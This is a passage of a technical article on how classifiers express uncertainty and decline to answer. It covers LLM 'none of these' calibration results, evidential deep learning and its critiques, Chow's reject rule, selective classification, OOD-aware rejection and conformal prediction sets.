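| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | – | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6% | – | 1.8% | 4.7% |
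| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | – | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.0% | – | 22.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.9% | – | 24.4% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | – | 26.0% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made correct decisions at almost the same rate, but GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly 30 times as many silent mistakes. Both could choose "None of these", so offering that option does not ensure that a model's confidence is sensible. The GPT models stated high confidence almost every time. Asking for confidence differently or rewording the extra option might change these figures.

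ZeroPoint's main weakness is ranking the options. When the list contained the right option, ZeroPoint ranked it first in only 43.8% of cases, 12 to 15 percentage points behind the other three models that return scores. On support tickets, it found the right queue about a quarter of the time. It partly made up for this by choosing "none" more reliably. When no option was right, it still picked one in 31.8% of cases, while Laya did so in 54.9%, Clef-flash in 49.1% and Strands Decider in 39.3%. A fixed zero cannot improve the ranking, because it changes only the comparison between an option and "none". Marín expects a larger encoder to improve the ranking.

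Because its encoder is small, ZeroPoint needs little storage or computing time. Its files total 89 megabytes, and a typical decision takes 42 milliseconds on a two-core processor, compared with 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. The order of the options also doesn't affect ZeroPoint's answers, whereas shuffling them changed 7.3% of Strands Decider's.

Commercial models now offer this kind of choice too. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, its model Jev picks an option from a supplied list and returns probabilities and a confidence score. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, dates its release to mid-September 2026. The probabilities cover only the supplied options, so a developer who wants "none of these" as a possible answer has to add it to the list.

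When Marín trained ZeroPoint further on 300 labelled tickets from a company, confident mistakes on missing queues fell from 19.3% to 2.0% on this test, and the right queue came first in 38.0% of cases instead of 24.3%. The model became slightly worse at recognising unrelated texts, with AUROC falling from 0.993 to 0.952. Training only the last four of the encoder's twelve layers avoided most of this loss and eliminated the confident mistakes.

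## Does evidential deep learning measure missing evidence?

A classifier that gives cat, dog and toad a probability of one third each may have found equal support for all three or no support for any. Evidential deep learning is designed to distinguish these cases. The network outputs an amount of support for each class. These amounts don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the smaller their sum, the more belief is left unassigned.

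### Belief that no single class receives

The idea comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability divides a total of one among the individual classes. Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. Suppose a blurred photograph justifies a belief of 0.6 in "cat" and leaves 0.4 with the set of all three animals. The plausibility of a class is the total belief that does not rule it out, so "cat" has a plausibility of 1. "Dog" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. The theory represents complete ignorance by assigning all the belief to the full set.

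Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 2001, gives belief only to single classes and to the full set. It matches each such division to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the points of the probability simplex. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, used this match to build a classifier. They replaced softmax with a ReLU, so that the network outputs a non-negative evidence eₖ for each class, and defined

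αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, belief in class k = eₖ/S, unassigned mass u = K/S

The αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and the beliefs and u add up to one. The class probabilities are the distribution's mean, pₖ = αₖ/S. The table shows three cases, with the standard deviation of the first class's probability under the distribution in the last column.

| Evidence | S | Unassigned mass | Class probabilities | Spread |
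|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.24 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 30 | 0.1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.08 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.1 | 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.04 |

The class probabilities still add up to one and are the same in the first two rows; the new information is in S. Each class probability is the belief in that class, eₖ/S, plus an equal share of the unassigned mass, u/K. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) generalises this so that the shares can follow each class's base rate.

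Some later networks use eₖ = exp(zₖ) instead of a ReLU. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the logits (8, 4, 4) and (−8, −12, −12), but these networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.964 and 0.333, with unassigned masses of 0.001 and 0.9999. The unassigned mass u is K / (K + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), which is the probability of "none" from the softmax with a constant C = K in the denominator, so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does.

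Because every αₖ is at least 1, the top probability cannot exceed 1 − (K − 1)/S, so a network that outputs little evidence cannot give any class a high probability. But it can still output a lot of evidence for an unfamiliar input. In the earlier ReLU example, the logits were 15, 5 and −10 at a distance of 50 from the origin. Applying ReLU to these logits gives evidence of (15, 5, 0), which leaves an unassigned mass of 0.13 and a top probability of 0.70. Farther out, the unassigned mass approaches zero and the top probability approaches 0.75. If an exponential replaces the ReLU, the unassigned mass is already below one in a million at a distance of 50.

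### Training the evidence

Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. If yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this gives

L = Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

The first term is the error of the class probabilities and the second is their variance. For a cat with evidence (27, 0, 0), the loss is 0.011. If the animal is a toad, the same evidence gives a loss of 1.81, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. Training can therefore reduce the loss on a mistake by removing evidence.

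A second term strengthens this effect. It removes the evidence for the correct class, then measures how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With evidence (27, 0, 0), this penalty is zero if the correct class is cat and 4.11 if it is toad. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network does not learn to output no evidence for difficult examples too early. Sensoy and colleagues added the penalty because a shape such as a large loop can count as evidence for a zero even when it is part of a six.

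Both terms apply only to examples of the known classes, so low evidence for a lorry would have to come from how the network extrapolates, as with softmax.

The original experiments were nevertheless encouraging. One evidential network learned handwritten digits and was tested on letters, while another learned five CIFAR-10 classes and was tested on the other five. On the unfamiliar images, the evidential networks gave class probabilities closer to an even split than softmax, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks did. Accuracy on digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for softmax.

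The experiment showed that evidential training lowers confidence on some unfamiliar images, but not how well it separates them from familiar ones, because Sensoy and colleagues plotted results for the unfamiliar images alone and gave no AUROC. They also compared all the methods by the entropy of their class probabilities, so they did not test the unassigned mass.

### Prior and posterior networks

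Two related designs specify more about how a model should behave on unfamiliar inputs. One is the prior network, introduced by Malinin and Gales in 2018, which also learns from outlier data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training targets. A photograph of a cat has the target α = (1 + ν, 1, 1), where ν is usually 100 or 1,000, and an outlier has the target (1, 1, 1). Outlier exposure and prior networks both train for equal class probabilities on outliers, but prior networks also set a target for the total evidence.

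The 2018 loss worked poorly when classes overlapped. If a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, half its labels pull the distribution towards one corner of the simplex and half towards the other. The loss is then lowest for a single distribution broad enough to cover both corners, which can reduce accuracy. In 2019 Malinin and Gales reversed the direction of the KL divergence. With this change, the Dirichlet parameters that minimise the loss for such a photograph are (1 + ν/2, 1 + ν/2, 1), which give a distribution concentrated halfway between "cat" and "dog".

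Charpentier and colleagues proposed posterior networks in 2020, which need no outliers. These calculate the evidence for a class as

eₖ = (number of training examples of class k) × (density of class k at the input's features)

With 1,000 training examples and a density of 0.02, the evidence is 20. The density, and therefore the evidence, falls to nearly zero far from all the training features. This addresses extrapolation directly, but only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. When Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with two features, the density model correctly gave high uncertainty to empty regions, but the network placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones.

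### What minimises the loss?

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that training of this kind does not produce a faithful measure of missing knowledge. Labels provide information about the class probabilities, because averaging over many of them shows how often each class occurs, but they provide none about how uncertain the network should be about those probabilities.

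They illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose a classifier has to estimate the probability of heads, and half the tosses so far have been heads. If its estimate stays at 1/2, increasing S reduces the variance term and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Without a penalty, the loss is therefore lowest when the distribution is concentrated entirely at 1/2, however many tosses there have been.

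A penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution prevents this, but then the penalty's weight λ largely determines the uncertainty. The uncertainty also depends on the true probability. If the coin is fair, concentrating the distribution around 1/2 lowers the expected loss very little, so a flat distribution can be the best choice even for a learner given the true probability. The penalty also applies to every training example, so its influence does not fade as data accumulate, unlike that of a prior in ordinary Bayesian learning.

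Shen and colleagues calculated the optimum exactly for several methods that use cross-entropy and penalise the evidence for every class:

αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for the input x. The total is always K + 1/λ, so the best unassigned mass is the same for every familiar input. With three classes it is 0.03 for λ = 0.01 and 0.23 for λ = 0.1. An obvious cat and a photograph that could equally well show a cat or a dog have the same value. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

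Trained networks behaved as the formula predicts. As Shen and colleagues added training data, test accuracy rose, but the networks' epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant when it should have fallen.

The formula does not quite apply to the original 2018 loss, because its penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class. For an image that is clearly a cat, that loss keeps falling as the evidence for "cat" grows. The final amount of evidence then depends on when training stops, so it is no better a measure of the network's uncertainty.

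Shen and colleagues found that two proofs in the 2022 criticism treat the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem that a small λ still leads to complete certainty fails. The theorem that uncertainty does not vanish for large λ holds for every positive λ.

The simulation results of Bengs and colleagues also differ from what the formula implies. For a fair coin and λ = 1, average entropy fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. The maximum, for a uniform distribution, is 9.97 bits. These values match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, whereas a penalty applied to every toss would have kept the entropy close to the maximum. Reducing λ as the dataset grows would also let the entropy fall, but Bengs and colleagues object that the developer would then control the uncertainty from outside.

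### Comparison with retrained classifiers

To check whether uncertainty estimates are faithful, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing them with the results of training an ordinary classifier many times, each time on a new sample of data from the same source. The spread of the classifier's predictions for an input shows how much they depend on the particular training set. An evidential network should predict this spread after training only once.

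They tested this on a two-class problem with a single input x. The probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training examples covered only values of x from 0 to 0.5. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and trained 100 ordinary networks to provide a reference distribution. Without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was far too narrow, and its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference at all penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.5, especially where there were no training data.

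Some evidential methods calculate the loss from the average class probabilities. This loss doesn't determine the amount of evidence, because evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) gives the same average probabilities and so the same loss. In the experiment, repeated training on the same data gave very different amounts of evidence.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Its weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and training distributes that total among them. The resulting values can still be useful for OOD detection, which only requires ranking inputs.

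### Evidence as a detection score

Evidential networks may therefore detect unfamiliar inputs for much the same reason that energy scores do. Shen and colleagues point out that prior networks are trained to produce a large total S on familiar inputs and a small one on outliers, which is almost the same as fine-tuning a classifier's energy. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection generally improved as λ became smaller, down to 0.0001. At that value, the formula sets a target of about 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image. This target makes little sense as a measure of knowledge, but it allows a larger difference in evidence between familiar and unfamiliar images.

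The table shows some of the AUROCs, with mutual information as the score. Mutual information measures how much the class probabilities vary under the Dirichlet distribution. The distilled ensemble is a single network that learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from several separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
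|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Prior network, 2019 version | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.616 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.766 |

Three of the four methods do well on CIFAR-10, but the results on CIFAR-100 are not impressive. For comparison, Ding and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.803 for ordinary softmax confidence on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, though they used a different network and a slightly different test set. The prior network did poorly on CIFAR-10 even though it was one of the few methods trained on outliers. Shen and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, and detection improved when they removed it.

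They recommend distillation because an ensemble provides a real spread to learn from. In their version, they train each network in the ensemble on a different random subset of the data, then train one evidential network to match the spread of the ensemble's predictions. Its uncertainty does fall as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.972 for detecting house numbers and 0.896 for detecting Tiny ImageNet. It needs only one network at test time, but the developer has to train the whole ensemble first, and detection improved as the ensemble grew from 5 to 100 networks.

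### Simpler losses and ordinary softmax

Later work suggests that several parts of the original method are optional. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, describe a 2024 revision called R-EDL, which replaces the 1 added to each class's evidence with an adjustable number and removes the variance term from the loss. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024; journal version 2025) also argues for dropping the KL penalty to improve OOD detection.

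These changes may make better detectors, but they do not make the evidence less dependent on the developer's choices. For example, with evidence of (27, 0, 0), reducing the number added to each class's evidence from 1 to 0.1 lowers the unassigned mass from 0.1 to 0.011 and raises the top probability from 0.933 to 0.993.

Hayta and colleagues simplify the method further by applying an ordinary loss to the average class probabilities, instead of averaging the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. They prove that the difference between the two losses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/S. For a cat image with evidence (27, 0, 0), cross-entropy is 0.070 with the original method and 0.069 with the simpler one. With no evidence, the values are 1.50 and 1.10, so the approximation is worst when evidence is scarce.

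If the evidence is exp(zₖ) and nothing is added to it, the class probabilities equal the softmax probabilities. In this sense, an ordinary softmax network is a simplified evidential classifier. But its loss does not constrain the overall scale of the evidence, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the evidence by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To compare the methods, Hayta and colleagues trained networks to recognise 30 spoken words. They measured uncertainty with either entropy or the unassigned mass, and withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the rest were right. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of all recordings that the network then answered correctly.

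| Method | Accuracy before withholding | Using entropy | Using unassigned mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 96.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Original evidential cross-entropy | 96.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| The same without KL penalty | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Simplified evidential cross-entropy | 96.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The results varied by several points between the five runs of each method, so only large differences between methods are meaningful. Ordinary softmax with entropy did at least as well as any evidential method. The unassigned mass predicted mistakes poorly for softmax and for the evidential network without a KL penalty. Hayta and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the unassigned mass useful, but their simplified evidential network did equally well without the penalty, so it cannot be the only way to make the unassigned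 mass useful.

All the recordings contained words the networks had learned, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs. But it weakens the case for using an evidential network to predict its own mistakes, since ordinary softmax did this at least as well with a simpler loss.

If the critics and Hayta and colleagues are all correct, "evidence" in most of these networks is a score for how strongly an input matches the learned classes, not a count of supporting observations, and an unassigned mass of 0.1 is not a 10% chance of anything. A developer can still reject inputs whose scores are unusually low compared with those of familiar inputs. Posterior networks and distilled ensembles come closer to measuring evidence in the everyday sense, because their uncertainty depends on the training data in a defined way, but posterior networks need a good density model and distilled ensembles require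 training many networks.

### Rules that leave belief unassigned

Evidence can also come from readable rules. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) introduces FERL, which learns a tree of rules such as "if the length is low and the weight is high". A rule can apply partly, with a strength φ between 0 and 1. The rule gives each class a mass of φ times that class's share of the training examples the rule covers, and leaves 1 − φ unassigned.

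FERL combines the rules with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their masses, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to one. Suppose one rule supports "cat" with strength 0.6 and another supports "dog" with strength 0.5:

| Combination | Mass before rescaling | Mass after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Dog | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Unassigned | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 |
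| Contradiction | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | – |

The classifier returns every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the highest belief in any class. The plausibilities are 0.71 for "cat", 0.57 for "dog" and 0.29 for "toad", and the highest belief is 0.43, so it returns "cat or dog". If no rule applies, all the mass is unassigned and FERL returns the full list of classes, which counts as abstaining.

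Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. Five rules that each support "cat" with strength 0.6 leave only 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, of the belief unassigned, even if they all test nearly the same thing. The largest version of FERL therefore combines only the final rules of the tree and ignores the intermediate ones.

On 30 tabular datasets, this version was 83.2% accurate, compared with 79.8% for a standard decision tree, 84.7% for an evidential neural network and 86.6% for a random forest. It returned a single class for 74% of inputs, and its answers included the right class 92% of the time.

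Unlike the neural networks above, FERL limits how its evidence extrapolates. A rule's strength falls to zero once a measurement it tests goes slightly beyond the range seen in training. An input with extreme values can therefore leave all the belief unassigned, and always does if every rule's strength is zero.

New classes within the usual ranges are harder to detect, because the rules still apply and the unassigned mass is uninformative. For these, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use a separate score, which measures how unusual an input is on the measurements that the applicable rules do not test. When they left one class out of training, this score detected it with an average AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.774 for nearest neighbours and 0.542 for softmax entropy. FERL still accepted 63.5% of the new-class inputs at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On bird photographs described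 by attributes such as wing colour, its AUROC was 0.682, slightly lower than 0.705 for nearest neighbours.

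## When should a classifier decline to answer?

Every score described so far, from softmax confidence to an evidential network's unassigned mass, needs a threshold before a classifier can use it to decline to answer. Most of the experiments used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This makes methods easy to compare but doesn't account for the harm done by mistakes and refusals. A wrong tag in a photo album hardly matters, but a wrong diagnosis can be far worse than a referral to a specialist.

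### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, which gives the rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970:

abstain if maxₖ p(k | x) < 1 − c

If a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and abstaining incurs a loss of c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. With three classes, the top probability is never below 1/3, so abstaining is never the better choice if c is more than 2/3.

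If some errors are worse than others, the classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, including abstaining. Suppose the loss is 1 for missing a tumour, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for referring the scan to a specialist. The classifier should then answer "no tumour" if the probability of a tumour is below 0.05, answer "tumour" if it is above 0.5, and refer the scan if it is in between. It would refer a scan with a 90% chance of showing no tumour but answer "tumour" for one with a 60% chance of showing a tumour, which no single threshold on the top probability would do.

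The rule also needs accurate probabilities. With c = 0.2, a network that reports 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time will answer with an expected loss of 0.3, although abstaining would have a loss of 0.2.

### When the probability assumes a known class

Softmax outputs can be accurate and still be the wrong probabilities for Chow's rule, because they assume that the input belongs to a known class. Let qₖ be the softmax output for class k, and let u be the probability that the input belongs to none of the classes. The true probability of class k is then (1 − u)qₖ, and the rule becomes

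abstain if maxₖ qₖ < (1 − c) / (1 − u)

The correct threshold on softmax confidence therefore varies with the input. If u is greater than c, this threshold exceeds one and the classifier should abstain however confident it is. For example, if a picture of a lorry gets a softmax output of 0.99 for "dog" and u = 0.95, the estimated probability that it shows a dog is about 5%, but the softmax output passes a fixed threshold of 0.8. A classifier with a well-trained "none" output estimates (1 − u)qₖ directly, so Chow's rule applies to it unchanged.

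A fixed threshold can even favour the wrong inputs, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. The table gives the true probabilities for two photographs.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Toad | None of these | Top softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

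"Cat" has a 40% chance of being right for both inputs A and B, but softmax confidence is twice as high for B because half of B's probability belongs to classes outside the classifier's list. If the goal is only to reject new classes, the classifier should reject B, but a softmax threshold would reject A first.

### Coverage and risk

In many applications, nobody can quantify the harm of abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate. They use two measures for a classifier that can abstain: coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If it answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Varying the confidence threshold for answering traces out a risk-coverage curve. *Deep Neural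 Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve: limit the risk and maximise coverage, or require a minimum coverage and minimise risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees a maximum risk, with a small chance δ of failure. It uses labelled examples held out from training and searches for the threshold that accepts the most inputs while staying within the limit. Suppose n held-out examples pass a threshold and e of them are wrong. The method calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate from

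Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / t

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n, and t is the number of thresholds that the search tries. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing e or fewer errors would be only δ/t. With 5,000 held-out examples, t is 13. If δ = 0.001 and 500 examples pass without a single error, b is still 1.9%. Promising an error rate of 1% takes nearly 1,000 examples without an error.

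The table shows the coverage they achieved on test images with softmax confidence as the score and δ = 0.001.

| Maximum error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | – | 59.5% | 65.0% |

The error rate on the test images never exceeded the calculated bound. The bound holds for any confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was about 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with a score based on random dropout.

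The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Suppose a classifier answers 78.6% of familiar inputs and gets 1% of those answers wrong. If 5% of inputs are OOD and half of these pass the threshold, then out of 10,000 inputs it answers 7,467 familiar ones, with about 75 errors, and 250 OOD ones, all wrongly. The error rate among its answers rises from 1% to 4.2%, and the method has no way to detect the increase.

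### Why one score is not enough

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when both familiar and OOD inputs occur. Let π be the share of OOD inputs, r(x) the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is familiar, and g(x) the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. If abstaining costs c and answering an OOD input costs d, comparing the expected costs gives

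abstain if r(x) + (d − c) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > c

This rule reduces to Chow's rule when there are no OOD inputs, and to the corrected version given above when d = 1. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form. The rule needs two scores because r(x) and g(x) can disagree completely.

Franc and colleagues illustrate this with three known classes whose inputs are numbers around −1, 1 and 3, and OOD inputs that fall close to 3. A quarter of all inputs are OOD. The table shows the formula's results at three points for c = 0.2 and d = 1.

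| x | r(x) | g(x) | Combined score | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | practically 0 | 0.12 | Answer |
| 0 | 0.51 | practically 0 | 0.51 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.09 | 5.1 | 1.45 | Abstain |

An ideal OOD detector accepts the input at 0 because it is certainly familiar, even though it lies halfway between two classes. An ideal error detector accepts the input at 3 because the classifier would usually be right if the input were familiar. Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 15.7% with g(x) alone and 13.3% with g(x) and r(x) combined, while r(x) alone could not meet the requirements.

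The same conflict appeared with real images. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, ViM was the best of six single scores at detecting letters, with an AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.936 for MSP. But when each score accepted 80% of the digits, the classifier misclassified 0.19% of the digits accepted by ViM and 0.01% of those accepted by MSP. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the two scores had almost the same AUROC (0.872 and 0.871), but the error rate was 1.23% with ViM and 0.68% with MSP. Combining MSP with a nearest-neighbour score gave a better AUROC, 0.896, and a slightly lower error rate, 0.65%.

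In practice, g(x) is hard to estimate because it depends on OOD inputs that the developer may never have seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone if it must work for every possible distribution of OOD inputs.

One solution is to record unlabelled inputs after deployment and train a second classifier to distinguish them from the training data. Let g(x) be the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density in the training distribution. If the two collections are the same size and half of the recorded inputs are OOD, the odds that x came from the recordings are 0.5g(x) + 0.5, so odds of 5.5 imply g(x) = 10. The method also estimates the share of recorded inputs that are OOD, so nobody has to label them.

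The table shows results for an ImageNet classifier. The cost is the average of the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of OOD images accepted, averaged again over all thresholds. SSB-hard is a near-OOD dataset, and ReAct is a detector that limits unusually large features before computing the energy.

| Score | Cost on SSB-hard | Cost on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5% | 9.4% |
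| MSP and ReAct | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Learned g(x) | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| MSP and learned g(x) | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Adding a detector trained only on in-distribution data did not help on near-OOD inputs. Adding the learned ratio helped a lot, but half of the unlabelled images came from the same OOD dataset as the test images. Narasimhan and colleagues used different sources, training a CIFAR-100 system with random web images as outliers and testing it on house numbers. It scored 0.289 on a similar measure, where lower is better, compared with 0.318 for MSP and 0.204 for a combination of two scores that used no outliers.

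A system with separate thresholds for the two scores also needs both set in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested it on handwritten digits. They measured F1, which here rewards correct answers on familiar images and penalises every other accepted answer. F1 was 24.4 with MSP, 24.9 with ReAct and 26.0 with both, but the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, so choosing the right thresholds mattered more in this test than adding a second score.

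### How many refused inputs are unfamiliar?

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but how well a detector works for its users does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 33% accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It would reject 67 OOD inputs and 495 familiar ones, so about 88% of its rejections would be mistaken.

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
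| 9,900 familiar inputs | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 OOD inputs | 33 | 67 |

Of the 562 refused inputs, 67 (about 12%) are OOD. That share would be 60% if 10% of all inputs were OOD, and 1.3% if 0.1% were. Franc and colleagues note that OOD images make up more than half of some benchmarks, so refusals look much more accurate there than they would in most applications.

A better detector would barely change this result. Even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, they would make up only 17% of refusals, because the threshold would still reject 495 familiar inputs. Loosening the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but it would usually let through more OOD inputs.

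Refusing a familiar input helps if the classifier would have labelled it wrongly. If each refusal carries a penalty of 0.2 and each wrong answer a penalty of 1, the 562 refusals add up to a penalty of 112.4. They prevent 67 wrong answers about OOD inputs, so the detector lowers the total penalty only if the classifier would also have misclassified at least 46 of the 495 refused familiar inputs. When OOD inputs are rare, a detector's value can therefore depend on how well it catches errors on familiar inputs.

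### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction offers an alternative to refusing outright. It returns a set of classes and promises that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A simple version uses one minus the softmax output as a "nonconformity" score, which is high when a class fits the input badly:

1. Calculate the score of the correct class for each of 999 held-out examples.
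2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every class with a softmax output of at least 0.3. Outputs of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) give the set "cat", and outputs of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) give "cat or dog". A developer can send a person every input whose set contains more than one class.

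The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability: the held-out examples and the new input must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee is for average coverage over inputs, so coverage can be 99% on easy photographs and much lower on hard ones. It doesn't apply when an animal classifier is shown a lorry, because no set of animals contains the right answer. If softmax gives the lorry 0.99 for "dog", the method returns "dog" alone, which looks like a confident and reliable answer.

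Ideally, prediction sets would be small for easy inputs and large for hard or unfamiliar ones. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that scores based only on softmax cannot achieve this reliably. In one example, two CIFAR-100 images had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, but the network ranked the correct class first for one and 27th for the other. Their energies differed much more clearly, at −32.49 and −14.08.

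They therefore multiply each nonconformity score by log(1 + exp(−βE(x)))/β, where E is the energy and β is a positive parameter. This factor is close to −E when the energy is far below zero. Multiplying the scores by it is equivalent to dividing the threshold by it, so in the example the threshold for the hard image is about 2.3 times as lenient. The coverage guarantee still holds for familiar data because the held-out scores are scaled in the same way.

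The table shows average set sizes at 95% coverage for a CIFAR-100 network, using three common softmax-based scores. The OOD images are photographs of scenes.

| Score | Familiar, without energy | Familiar, with energy | OOD, without energy | OOD, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 6.9 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 93.4 |
| RAPS | 8.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| SAPS | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 9.5 |

Using energy made the prediction sets for familiar images smaller with all three scores (APS, RAPS and SAPS), although it made almost no difference at 90% coverage. For unfamiliar images, only APS produced sets large enough to amount to a refusal. RAPS and SAPS penalise lower-ranked classes, which probably stops their sets from growing. An unfamiliar image with a large logit still gets a small set, because its energy is low.

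### Deferral in medicine

Several recent studies measured what deferral to a specialist would achieve, using stored data rather than following patients in a clinic. In *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) classified gene therapy viruses as empty, carrying single-stranded DNA or carrying double-stranded DNA, because a mix-up can trigger an immune response.

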